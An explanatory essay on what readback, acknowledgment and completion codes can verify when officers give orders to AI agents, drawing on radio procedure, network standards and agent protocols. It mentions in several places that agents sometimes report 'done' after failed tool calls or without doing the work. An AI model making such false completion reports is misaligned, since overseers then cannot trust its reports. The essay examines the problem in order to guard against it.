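# What acknowledgment and readback can and cannot verify about what an AI agent did

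## How acknowledgment protocols work and why AI agents are given them

A closed-loop acknowledgment protocol is a procedure for giving orders by voice or message. The receiver repeats the order, the sender checks the repetition and corrects it if necessary, and the receiver then accepts the order, carries it out and reports back. An acknowledgment is any reply that signals a message has reached the receiver, so a single loop contains several. Pilots, sailors, soldiers, nurses and reactor operators all use some version of the procedure. Armed forces are now bringing AI agents into their staff work, and an officer can give an agent an order in plain English and get back "understood" and "done". These replies look like a trained person's, but their value as evidence that anything happened is harder to judge.

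### One loop, step by step

Sailors on a ship's bridge use all the steps of the procedure. The officer in charge of steering gives the helmsman an order, "Left fifteen degrees rudder." The helmsman answers, "Left fifteen degrees rudder, aye." The repeated words are the readback, which lets the officer compare what he hears with what he said. This comparison is called the hearback, and the officer usually does it silently.

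If the helmsman had said "right fifteen", the officer would have corrected him and repeated the order, and the helmsman would have read it back again. The "aye" is the acceptance, which promises compliance. The helmsman then executes the order by turning the wheel, and when the rudder reaches its angle he makes a completion report: "My rudder is left fifteen degrees." The officer says "Very well", which completes the exchange.

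The effect, which is the change the order was meant to produce, comes later still, when the bow swings to port. If the ship has no speed through the water, the bow may not swing at all, even though the helmsman has done everything right.

Other trades skip or combine some of these steps. A pilot's readback normally also counts as acceptance, and the controller can watch the aircraft descend on radar without waiting for the pilot to report it. A doctor who telephones a prescription to a ward hears it read back, but may learn only from the patient's chart that someone gave the dose.

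### The fault that the loop removes

The readback loop catches errors caused by unreliable channels. Radio signals fade, engine noise obscures digits, and two aircraft with similar call signs share a frequency. If an order is lost, the sender hears no readback and tries again. If it is garbled, the sender can usually hear the error in the readback. If the wrong aircraft picks it up, the readback arrives under the wrong call sign, or two readbacks arrive at once.

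Simple arithmetic shows why repeating a message is an effective check. Suppose, for illustration, that noise corrupts a runway number once in a hundred transmissions, independently in each direction, and that the sender listens to the readback. A receiver who has the wrong number will seem to read back the right one only if both transmissions are corrupted and the second error happens to reverse the first. The probability that both are corrupted is already only one in ten thousand, so a correct readback is strong evidence that the words arrived intact. The procedure doesn't check what the receiver does next, which depends on his training and, often, on his self-interest, as when a helmsman is aboard the ship he steers.

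Air traffic controllers require pilots to read back the safety-critical parts of a clearance, such as altitudes, headings and runways. Military radio operators use fixed procedure words, including ROGER to mean they have received a message and WILCO to mean they will comply with it. Ships' crews repeat helm and engine orders back to the officer who gave them. In hospitals, a nurse who takes a prescription or an urgent laboratory result by telephone writes it down and reads it back. Nuclear plant operators use three-way communication, in which the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms it.

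### What an AI agent is, and what its user sees

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands to software or machines and reading the results. The model alone only produces text, and a surrounding program makes it an agent. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, calls that program scaffolding and lists its parts as tools, memory and planning loops. Agents edit files and fill in forms, for example, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of joint guidance that the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in five countries issued in May 2026.

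The work goes in rounds. First the program sends the model the order and a list of the tools it may use. The model answers with a tool call, which is a command to outside software in a fixed format, such as a request to write a new departure time into a particular record. The program passes the command to the database and adds the response, which may be a confirmation, an error code or nothing, to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another tool call or writes ordinary prose. If it writes prose, the program typically treats the task as finished and shows the prose to the user.

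The model therefore generates the closing message the same way it generates tool calls. In the basic design, no component checks that message against the results the tools returned. The model can write "done" even after a tool returns an error, and agents do sometimes report work they did not do.

A staff officer may never see anything except that closing message. One task can generate dozens of tool calls and pages of machine output, and the officer delegated the job to avoid reading them. Summaries can also save hours of staff work. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, built a bot that went through a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said the commander could ask each morning what had happened and get a summary, including the number of late movements,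 in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours producing the same summary (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The commander could question those people, who had handled the records themselves, but the bot gives him a paragraph, and he would have to look beyond it to see the records.

### What armed forces have fielded and what they have proposed

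Transportation Command's bot reads records and writes about them. Most of the American military agents for which officials have given details do work of that kind. Many run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, which had more than 2 million users in one week according to the official whom Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported in September. In March, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported, the platform gained a tool called Agent Designer, with which staff can build their own agents without writing code. The Department of War, in *Launch of Agent Designer*, gave automatic after-action reports as an example of their use. (Department of War is the government's current name for the Department of Defense.)

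It is unclear how many such agents exist. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted an official, Glassman, as saying that staff had built 100,000. A month later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the platform had deployed over 60,000. By late June, his office, the CDAO (2026), was writing of hundreds of thousands. Perhaps one official counted agents built and another counted agents in use. None of the three figures separates agents that can change a record in another system from assistants that only answer questions, which is the distinction that matters for the value of a completion report. Stanley's examples, searching the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, both involve answering questions.

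Military reporting is moving into software. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team's Spot Report Agent had cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with an application on the Maven Smart System, but did not call the application an agent. Maven is a command-and-control platform that Palantir develops for the Pentagon, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) also lists logistics, readiness and supply chain data among the platform's uses.

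Army Cyber Command has gone further toward agents that act. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that it was creating an "agent workforce" to operate, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command decides task by task what an agent may do alone and what a person should check. Eubank said that, for now, all of the work has a human in the loop and people check the agents' output daily. These checks are a safeguard, but they catch less if people only read the agent's account of its work instead of inspecting the system it worked on.

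The Pentagon launched a more ambitious project, Agent Network, in June. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they do not select or strike targets by themselves. The department also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that deployment was not complete at launch. Defense One (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

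Several other efforts are still plans or experiments. Stanley told Congress that his office and US European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, partly to automate processes. His office, the CDAO, says its Enterprise Agents project is still building the playbook for deploying agents in office workflows. In July, the Army Research Laboratory described COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool, in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Stanley also reported two-way data sharing with GATES and TRAC2ES, the military's systems for air cargo and for moving patients. An agent could use such a link to write to a logistics record as well as read it, although Stanley does not say that any agent does so.

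Nichols argues that the department should go well beyond this and command agents as subordinates instead of treating them as tools. He proposes a year of pilots in which about half a dozen officers each run a unit of ten people, with agents making up the rest. The pilots would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not include lethal force. The proposal is his own, not Air Force policy, and his experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby in which agents running on computers in his basement look for underpriced AI hardware. He acknowledges that this experience does not carry over to combat. He also says that the human at the top remains answerable for tasks as they pass down a chain of agents.

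Nichols wants agents that keep working when they are cut off from their commander. Unless another source was available, the commander would then learn what had happened mainly from what the agents reported once contact returned. Nichols would have each unit preserve its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. That is a thorough record of what people and agents were told to do, but it does not include the state of the systems that the agents were meant to change.

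Annett and Giordano (2025), at the National Defense University, argue in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that autonomous agents have no place as "primary drivers" of military command and control. They call behavior that exceeds a commander's intent "insubordination by algorithm" and prefer human-machine teaming, in which people keep judgment and responsibility. But people would still hand work to a machine and get an answer back, so the value of that answer matters in their model too.

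### Why the loop passes to agents

Older software took instructions through forms. A clerk typed 0900 into the box for departure time, which left little room for misreading. An agent takes instructions in sentences, and "move the 0600 to 0900" could refer to a convoy, a flight or a briefing. If the agent restates the order before it acts, which adds a few seconds, the officer can catch a misreading before the first tool call. Some coding agents already do much the same by writing out a plan and waiting for approval before they change any files.

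Habit is another reason to give agents acknowledgment protocols. An army that thinks of agents as subordinates may use the drills it already has for human subordinates. In the US Army, for example, leaders who have just received an operation order give the commander a confirmation brief, in which they state their understanding of the order's purpose and their own tasks. Nichols doesn't propose a similar drill for agents, but one would fit easily into his scheme, and a language model will produce the right sort of reply on request.

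### The convoy

In an invented but ordinary example, a logistics cell, the small staff team that plans and tracks transport, has a convoy due to leave at 0600. The cell orders an AI agent to change the departure to 0900 in the movement system, the database from which other units take their timings, and to notify the escort and the receiving depot. The agent reads the order back correctly, including both times and both recipients. The duty officer compares the readback with the order and finds no difference. The agent accepts the order and reports "done" a few minutes later.

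Full execution would have taken at least three tool calls, one to write to the database and two to send messages. Any of them could have failed while the others went through. The database may have refused the change because another user had the record open, in which case the trucks would leave at 0600 and the escort, which got its message, would arrive at 0900. The agent may have changed the record of a different convoy. The depot's notice may have gone to a mailbox that nobody reads. Even if all three calls succeeded, they would not guarantee what the cell wanted, which was trucks on the road at 0900 with their escort and a depot ready to unload them.

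The officer would read the same word in all of these cases. That word is a self-report, meaning that its only source is the party that was supposed to perform the action. The cell knows what it ordered, that the order was read back correctly, and that the recipient promised to carry it out and later claimed to have done so. The exchange gives the cell no independent confirmation of what happened to the convoy.

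## Received, understood, accepted, done: what each reply asserts

When an agent reports "done", the officer could take it to mean that the agent performed the steps he ordered, or that the result he wanted now exists. These claims differ from each other and from the claims that the order arrived or that the agent understood it. Radio manuals and network standards have separate replies for most of these claims, so they are a good source of definitions.

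Five conditions are enough to sort the replies, and the order "Send vehicle for mail" can illustrate all five. The order is a sample message in the CCEB's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016), the voice radio manual known as ACP 125. The CCEB is a joint communications board of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Receipt means the receiver has the message as the sender sent it. If static drowns out the word "mail", receipt has failed, even though the receiver heard something.

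Understanding means that sender and receiver would count the same actions as carrying out the order. Suppose the sender means the mail at the airfield, but the receiver thinks the order is about the mail at the port. The receiver got every word, but sending a truck to the port would carry out the order only as the receiver understood it.

Acceptance means the receiver has committed to carrying out the order. Execution means the receiver has performed the ordered action, on the right object and in time. In this example, a vehicle has left to fetch the mail. Effect means the change the sender wanted has happened, which here means the mail is in camp.

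The line between execution and effect depends on the wording of the order. A unit has executed "Send vehicle for mail" once the vehicle leaves, even if the post office is shut. If the order had been "Fetch the mail", a unit that returned without the mail would have failed to execute it. The wording of an order to an agent can matter in the same way, since "change the departure time in the database" requires less than "make sure the convoy leaves at 0900". The effect can also occur without execution, for instance if another unit brings the mail.

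### The radio words

ROGER means "I have received your last transmission satisfactorily". In the manual's example, a station that hears "Send vehicle for mail" answers ROGER and ends the exchange without promising to send a vehicle. The reply would be false if the operator had missed a word, but it would still be true if he later lost his written copy of the order.

A ROGER also covers only the station that sends it. To save time, a sender may have just one station give a receipt for a message sent to a whole group. In the manual's example, the message is "Send boat for mail". One station answers ROGER as directed, but another missed the word "mail" and has to ask for it.

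A readback tests receipt more strictly than a simple acknowledgment does. The sender says READ BACK, the receiver repeats the message word for word, and the sender replies CORRECT, or WRONG followed by the right version. In repeating the message, the receiver claims only that these are the words he received.

Some errors are in the message before anyone transmits it. In another of the manual's examples, a station questions the word "Haiphong" in an order to proceed there. The operator who sent the order checks with its originator and finds that the word should have been "Hong Kong". A readback would not have caught the error, because "Haiphong" matched the operator's text. The procedure word for such a query is VERIFY, but it starts a check of the order's wording, not of what anyone did about the order.

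ACKNOWLEDGE asks the addressee to confirm both receipt and understanding. CCEB distinguishes the addressee, for whom the order is meant, from the operator who works the radio. The operator can confirm receipt on his own, but an acknowledgment has to come from the addressee. In the manual's example, an operator who receives "Search Area Delta" answers ROGER and takes the message to his commanding officer or a representative. He transmits "I ACKNOWLEDGE" only when that officer directs him to, five minutes after the time on the order. If the officer had the wrong area in mind, the acknowledgment would be false even if he was sure he had understood.

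An AI agent usually has no such division of labor. One model writes "received" and "understood" in the same sentence, with no step in between. A developer could have the surrounding program issue the receipt, which would at least separate the fact that the message was delivered from the claim that it was understood.

WILCO means "I have received your message, I understand it and I will comply with it". It combines two claims with a promise, and only the addressee may use it. For a difficult ship maneuver, the sender may also need to know whether the addressee can perform it. If the captain is close by, the operator can answer WILCO at once. Otherwise he answers ROGER and sends WILCO when the captain orders it, which gives the captain time to consider whether he can comply.

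None of the procedure words in the manual's list means "done". EXECUTE is an order, not a report of completion. A commander who wants several ships to turn at the same instant sends the maneuver in advance and then transmits EXECUTE. The ship he has picked to answer replies ROGER, which confirms that it received the signal. Senders report completion in ordinary language, as in one of the manual's sample messages, "Convoy has arrived", followed by a time.

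### Codes on data links and computer networks

Military data links have a code for completion. The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-2045-47001 defines a header that American forces put on many of their digital tactical messages. The sender can use the header to request an automatic receipt, an acknowledgment by a human operator, or a reply about compliance.

The possible replies range from confirming receipt to reporting compliance. A machine receipt means the receiving computer has the message, and CANTPRO means the computer could not process it. OPRACK means a human operator has acknowledged the message. WILCO means the same as it does on the radio, HAVCO means "have complied", and CANTCO means "cannot comply".

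WILCO is more informative because receivers can also answer CANTCO. If every receiver had to answer WILCO, the sender would get the same reply from units that could comply and units that couldn't. Developers can give an AI agent a refusal code too, but it would help only if the agent used it when it lacked the access or information to carry out an order.

HAVCO is the code in the series that asserts that an order has been carried out. For the mail order, it would be false if no vehicle had left or if one had gone to the wrong place. HAVCO is still a self-report, and it does not indicate whether the mail came back.

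Computer networks have a similar division. Much internet data travels by TCP, a protocol that numbers every byte. The receiving computer returns the number of the next byte it expects, which confirms that all the earlier ones arrived. The sending computer keeps a copy of the data until it gets that confirmation, in case it has to resend it.

*Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, edited by Wesley Eddy (2022), repeats a caution from the original 1981 specification that an acknowledgment means only that the receiving TCP software has taken responsibility for delivering the data, not that the data has reached the end user. If the receiving program crashes before reading the data, the sender still has a valid acknowledgment for a message that no program used. Hospital systems deal with this by letting the sender request a second acknowledgment, which is sent after the receiving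 application, such as a laboratory's order system, has processed the message.

Web servers answer requests with numbered status codes. In *HTTP Semantics*, Roy Fielding, Mark Nottingham and Julian Reschke (2022) define code 202, "Accepted", for a request that the server has accepted but has not finished processing. They call the code "intentionally noncommittal". The server may still refuse the request when processing it, and HTTP gives the server no way to send a corrected code later. The client has to check back, typically at a status page the server has pointed it to.

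A 202 is therefore weaker than a WILCO, because it commits the server only to considering the request. This matters for agents because their tools often communicate over HTTP. If an agent receives a 202 from a booking system and writes "done", it is claiming that the booking exists when the request has only been queued.

| Condition | When it holds | Replies that assert it | What would make the reply false |
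|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The receiver has the message as sent | ROGER; readback; machine receipt; OPRACK, for a human operator; TCP acknowledgment, for the receiving TCP software only | Part of the message is missing or garbled |
| Understanding | Sender and receiver would count the same actions as compliance | I ACKNOWLEDGE; WILCO, in part | The receiver has a different action in mind |
| Acceptance | The receiver has undertaken to carry out the order | WILCO; HTTP 202 in a much weaker sense, since the server may still refuse | Strictly nothing, since the reply is a promise; it can be insincere, unauthorized or later broken |
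| Execution | The receiver has performed the ordered action | HAVCO | The receiver did not act, did only part of the work, or acted on the wrong object |
| Effect | The change that the sender wanted has come about | No code in these standards; a plain report such as "Convoy has arrived" | The change has not come about |

### FIPA's "agree" and "inform-done"

Computer scientists defined replies for software agents well before language models existed. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, traces this work to KQML in the 1990s and to FIPA-ACL, a language from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. FIPA-ACL's message types included requests, refusals and reports.

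In FIPA's *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (2002), one agent asks another to perform an action, and the other answers "refuse" or "agree". If it agrees, it must later send "failure", "inform-done" (the action is complete) or "inform-result" (the action is complete, with its outcome). On the surface, "agree" and "inform-done" look much like WILCO and HAVCO.

FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines messages by what agents believe and intend. Agent i may inform agent j of a proposition p only if i believes p and does not believe that j already has a view on p. Agent i intends the message to make j believe p too.

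For "inform-done", p is the statement that the action is complete. The condition on the sender is therefore B(i, "the action is complete"), which requires only that the sender believe the action is complete. An agent that wrongly believes the vehicle has left uses "inform-done" correctly, even though its report is false.

FIPA also defines "agree" as an inform message, in which the agent reports that it intends to perform the action once a stated condition holds. By this definition, the message describes the agent's state of mind and does not by itself create an obligation to the agent that asked.

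Michael Wooldridge (1998) raised a more basic objection in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, arguing that a standard is useful only if someone can determine whether a program follows it. To check an "inform-done" against FIPA's rule, an inspector would have to know what the program believed when it sent the message, and there was no accepted way to determine this for an arbitrary program. Even the complete source code wouldn't solve the problem, because a variable named "vehicle_sent" doesn't by itself amount to a belief about a vehicle.

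Wooldridge's remedy was to define messages in terms of knowledge, and knowledge in terms of a program's possible states. A program in a given state knows p if p is true in every situation in which the program could be in that state. An inspector with a model of the whole system can in principle work out what a program knows, though the computation may be very large. This rule is much stricter than FIPA's, because nobody can know something false. It's hard to see how to apply it to a language model connected to a real logistics network, because no one has a complete model of the possible situations.

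In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh objected to defining a message's meaning by the sender's private beliefs. Agents from different companies have to deal with each other without access to each other's code, so under such a definition the receiver can never show that the sender broke the rules. Singh wanted meanings that an observer could test against behavior.

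*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000) proposes defining messages by the public commitments they create. Each commitment has four parts: the debtor who owes it, the creditor it is owed to, the condition the debtor must make or keep true, and the social context, such as a market or an organization, whose rules govern it. An agent that sends "inform-done" publicly commits itself to the truth of what it reports. If it reports that a vehicle left and the gate log shows that none did, the agent has violated that commitment, whatever it believed.

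Singh kept a role for belief. In his scheme, an agent that informs another also commits itself to being sincere, so a mistake is still distinct from a lie. But the factual commitment comes first, and someone can test it without examining the agent's internal state.

Singh's account is more useful to an officer, who needs a false "done" to count as a failure even when the agent was sincere. That reply would pass under FIPA's rule. But a commitment doesn't produce the gate log, and it needs a debtor who can be held responsible for it. A company that supplies a faulty agent can lose a contract, and an officer who relies on one can face an inquiry. The model has nothing comparable to lose, so in practice the commitment has to fall on people or organizations.

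### Who marks a task "completed"

The designers of current agent protocols have mostly set this debate aside. According to Yuan and colleagues, the older languages were hard to scale because they relied on formal vocabularies. The newer protocols concentrate on moving well-formed messages between programs. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 of them and found increasingly mature support for transport, message formats and task tracking, but limited means for agents to clarify a request, align their context or verify that an action preserved the intended meaning. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the protocol will deliver the request intact but has no built-in step for asking which Springfield. Developers have to add that step themselves, in prompts or extra code.

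Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 so that agents from different makers could give each other work. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) builds on A2A to create a system in which the agents of reactor designers and of the US nuclear regulator would exchange questions and answers. The paper describes an A2A task as a unit of work that moves from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", with branches for failure, missing input and human authorization.

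These labels only partly match the five conditions. "Submitted" corresponds to receipt. "Working" implies that the remote agent has accepted the job, and the A2A specification also has a "rejected" state for refusals. An agent uses "completed" to report that it has carried out the job. No state corresponds to "understood". The closest is "input-required", which an agent can use to stop and ask a question. But an agent that has confidently misread the order has no reason to ask one.

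Under the A2A specification, the agent doing the work, or the server through which it operates, reports the task's status. The requesting agent reads that status by asking for it or by subscribing to updates. Dave and colleagues note that each participating agent tracks the task independently, but the requesting agent usually marks the task complete because the agent doing the work reported it complete. When both agents' logs list the task as completed, the match therefore shows only that the status message got through.

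The specification also allows the remote agent to be opaque, meaning it need not reveal its reasoning, memory or tools. Companies want this because they can offer an agent's services without exposing how it works. But the requesting agent may then see only the status and whatever output arrives with it.

A2A calls such outputs artifacts. According to Dave and colleagues, a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) identifies each artifact and exposes later tampering. How much this helps depends on the task. If the order was to draft an answer to a regulator's question, the artifact is the work, and a reviewer can read it. If the order was to change a record in someone else's database, the artifact may only be a more detailed report that the change was "done". The hash would show that nobody had altered the report since the agent wrote it, but not that the report was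 correct.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources. When an agent calls a tool, the server returns a result that may include an error flag. If the flag is missing, the specification treats the call as successful. A tool author who catches an error but forgets to set the flag will therefore make a failed call look successful.

The November 2025 version added tasks, an experimental feature for requests that take a long time. A task's state can be "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled", and the party that receives the request sets it. For a tool call, that party is the server running the tool, so the state comes from software closer to the database than the language model is.

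This makes "completed" in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a better source for the officer than the same word in A2A, at least when the tool is an ordinary program. The tool's author still decides what "completed" covers. A mail tool may return a completed task once it has handed a message to the mail server, long before the message reaches the depot. The officer may also see only the model's summary, not the MCP server's status.

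### Echoes, promises and assertions

These replies fall into three groups, according to what the speaker does by giving them. A readback repeats the message. When a station in the radio manual reads back "Convoy has arrived", its operator is showing the sender which words he heard, so the only mistake he can make is to get those words wrong. He isn't claiming that the convoy has arrived, and he may be a hundred miles away and not know whether it has.

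The "will comply" in WILCO is a promise. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing an existing one. The speaker may be insincere or may later break the promise, but the promise can't be a false report of a past event. FIPA's definition of "agree" blurs the distinction between promising and describing because it treats an undertaking as a statement about the sender's intentions.

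A receiver who replies HAVCO, "inform-done" or "completed" asserts that the ordered action has taken place. ROGER and "I understand" are also assertions, but about the message and the receiver's grasp of it. A receiver can repeat an order perfectly and sincerely promise to carry it out when no vehicle has moved. Only an assertion of execution or effect can be true or false about what the receiver did in response to the order.

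Fixed codes make it easy to tell whether a reply means received, understood, accepted, or done. Agents write ordinary prose, which often blurs these meanings. In "Understood, moving the departure to 0900", the agent first claims to understand the order. The rest could be a repetition of the order, a promise to carry it out, or a report that the change is under way, and a busy reader will probably assume whichever one they were hoping for.

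Promises in an agent's closing message need particular care because the agent may not carry them out. Suppose the agent writes, "I have changed the departure time and will notify the depot." A human clerk who wrote this would presumably then telephone the depot. But an agent's closing message normally ends the task, so the model makes no further tool calls until somebody prompts it again.

Some replies also commit the agent to more than others. An agent that replies "Done" doesn't specify which actions it means, or whether it means the action or its effect. "At 0412 I changed the departure time in record 4471 from 0600 to 0900" specifies the record, the old and new values, and the time of the change, any of which could be wrong. This detail tells the officer which record to open, but it doesn't make the report true, because an agent can produce the longer sentence as easily as the short one.

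## Why a correct reply does not prove the next step

Receipt, understanding, acceptance, execution and effect usually come in that order, but good evidence of one does not prove that the next will follow. An officer who hears his order read back without a mistake has learned something, but he may overestimate how much. The argument against treating evidence of one step as proof of the next has three premises.

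Premise 1: A reply is evidence of the conditions that had to hold for the receiver to send it.

Premise 2: A receiver can send a correct readback before taking any action on the order.

Execution also depends on conditions that matter only after the reply. The receiver must be willing and able to act and have access to the system it is meant to act on, and that system must be working.

Conclusion: A correct readback leaves open whether the receiver carries out the order.

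"Had to hold" in premise 1 is slightly too strong, because a lucky guess can also produce a correct reply. More accurately, a reply supports a condition to the extent that the receiver would have been less likely to send it if the condition had failed. A readback of "0900" is therefore strong evidence of receipt but weak evidence for most of what execution requires. For example, the receiver would send the same readback even if the database were going to refuse the change five minutes later.

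Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because a readback is meant to let the sender correct an error before anyone acts on it. If a developer disconnected all of an AI agent's tools, the model could still repeat the convoy order word for word, because it needs only the text of the order to do so.

The convoy example also illustrates premise 3. The agent may change the time and then end the task without notifying the depot, which is perhaps the closest a language model comes to a lack of will. It may have no tool for sending messages. It may have permission to read movement records but not to change them, or the database may be down for maintenance. The officer would have heard the same correct readback in every case.

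A correct readback rules out one cause of failure, that the order never reached the receiver, and so makes execution somewhat more likely. With people it is often slightly stronger evidence, since a pilot who reads back promptly is evidently awake and listening, which also helps him fly the aircraft. But a readback can't rule out the failures that come after it. Further acknowledgments don't help much either, because if a channel may lose any message, no finite exchange can make two parties certain even that they agree, a result known as the coordinated-attack problem.

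### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers ran into the same gap decades ago. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a short packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. The packet helped to control congestion but was of little use to application programs. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains that a program that sends a request needs confirmation that the other computer acted on it, and a great deal can go wrong between delivery and action. Only the program that was supposed to act can originate the necessary acknowledgment, which is "I did it" or "I didn't".

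"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" treats this as one case of a general principle, the end-to-end argument. Some functions depend on what an application is trying to do, and designers can implement them completely and correctly only with the help of the application at the ends of the communication system. The network between those ends can provide an incomplete version, which may still be useful for speed.

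Saltzer and colleagues' main example is a program that copies a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. A disk may return bad data, software may make a mistake in copying it, a processor may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash halfway. Perfect packet delivery would prevent only the network errors. They therefore add a step at the end. The program on computer B reads the new copy back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) and sends it to computer A for comparison with the checksum of the original. The program treats the transfer as complete only if the two match.

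This resembles a radio readback, except that computer B calculates its reply from the file on its disk instead of repeating the message it received. By the test in premise 1, a matching checksum is strong evidence of execution, because a computer with a damaged copy would almost never produce it by accident.

Programmers at MIT had relied on intermediate checks instead. A network there verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, so the programmers assumed transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to check them by hand against old printed listings.

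A machine receipt, a readback and a WILCO are like those hop-by-hop checks. Each covers one stretch of the order's path, and all three can be correct even if something goes wrong between the agent's promise and the database.

Intermediate checks are still worth having. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, and the sender checks only at the end and resends the whole file if anything is missing. A file of 100 packets would arrive whole on about 37% of attempts, and a file of 1,000 packets on about one attempt in 23,000. Repairing losses along the way avoids most of that resending, though the final check is still needed. Readback is useful in a similar way, because a wrong departure time is much easier to fix if it is caught within seconds than if it is discovered when the trucks leave.

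A missing acknowledgment is ambiguous too. The other computer may have crashed, or it may have done the work and its reply may be late or lost. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a sender who tries again may create a duplicate request, which only the application can recognize. If the logistics cell had told its agent to "put the departure back three hours", heard nothing and repeated the order, the convoy could have left at noon instead of 0900. An order to set the departure to 0900 is safer because carrying it out twice doesn't change the result.

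### Evidence runs down the levels

Psychologists who study conversation have arrived at a similar ordering. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, set out four levels at which a speaker and a listener have to coordinate. In their example, Alan asks Beth whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". Beth has to attend to his voice, identify his words, understand what he means by them, and consider answering. (This is Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, not the David Clark of the end-to-end argument.)

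Herbert Clark (1996) explains in *Grounding*, a chapter of his book on language use, that success at any level requires success at all the lower ones. Evidence of success at one level is therefore also evidence of success at the levels below it. When Beth answers "no", Alan can tell that she understood the question, so she must also have identified the words and heard his voice. Her earlier reply, "which new signs?", was evidence that she had caught the words but not what they referred to. Success at one level does not prove success at the next, since a person can understand a question and refuse to answer it, as Clark notes in another chapter, *Joint projects* (1996).

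On this ladder, a readback is direct evidence only of the first two levels, that the receiver paid attention and identified the words. WILCO belongs at the top level, where the listener takes up what the speaker has proposed. The ladder has no further level for carrying out an order. A question like Alan's hardly needs one, because Beth does what he asked by answering. But a receiver can agree at once to move a convoy and then do it later or never.

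Saltzer and colleagues made the same distinction when they designed SWALLOW, a network storage system. A program reading data from SWALLOW needed no separate acknowledgment, because the reply contained the data. A program writing data needed confirmation that the data was safely stored, which only the higher levels of the storage system could give. An agent that answers a question is like the program reading data, and one that changes a record elsewhere is like the program writing it.

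Adding execution as a fifth level above Clark's four shows what the officer can learn by checking the movement system. If he finds the departure set to 0900, he has good evidence that the agent received the order and understood the new time, even if he never heard a readback. The evidence isn't conclusive, since another clerk may have made the change.

Clark and Krych tested what a speaker gains by seeing the work. In each of 28 pairs of students, a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models from a prototype that only the director could see. Half of the directors could watch the builder's blocks, and a low barrier hid the blocks from the rest. Pairs averaged 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when they were hidden. On one model that the researchers timed in detail, confirming that each block was in the right place took 5 percent of the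 time with the blocks in view and 21 percent with them hidden.

Accuracy barely differed, however. The pairs made errors on five of 140 models with the blocks in view and on seven of 140 with them hidden, so spoken confirmation worked well here, though slowly. The builders had the blocks in front of them and no evident reason to misreport, and they often described what they saw. One said that a green block was "still not attached", which gave the director something specific to compare with the prototype. The experimenter also inspected every finished model and showed the pair any mistakes. An agent that writes only "done" gives the officer much less to check. In ten other pairs, the builder worked from a recording, with no conversation. Those pairs got 39 percent of the models wrong, so the loop is worth keeping even though it proves less than it seems to.

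### Reliable receivers and guaranteed action

When a good transport sergeant says WILCO, the commander can expect the trucks to move because of the sergeant's record, and he would get little done if he demanded proof every time. Suppose two units send the same WILCO, but one has nearly always complied and the other has complied about half the time. The commander should be more confident that the first will carry out the order. He learns from each reply that the unit has received this order and hasn't refused it, so he can apply the unit's record to it.

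Internet email depends on the reliability of the servers that relay it. A message passes through a series of them, any of which might lose it, and the original design had no end-to-end confirmation. Clark and Blumenthal (2011) write in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* that this works because engineers are expected to build the servers to a very high standard. They also repeat a story from a volunteer in Africa whose mail server often crashed or lost messages. Because its users could no longer rely on the server, they began numbering their messages in the subject line and acknowledging the numbers by return email, which gave them a check that didn't depend on trusting it.

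A useful record has to consist of tasks whose results someone checked, because a list of an agent's past "done" messages would count every false one as a success. The record also has to come from the same sort of receiver doing the same sort of work, so it may no longer apply if a developer gives the agent a new model or new tools, which can happen overnight.

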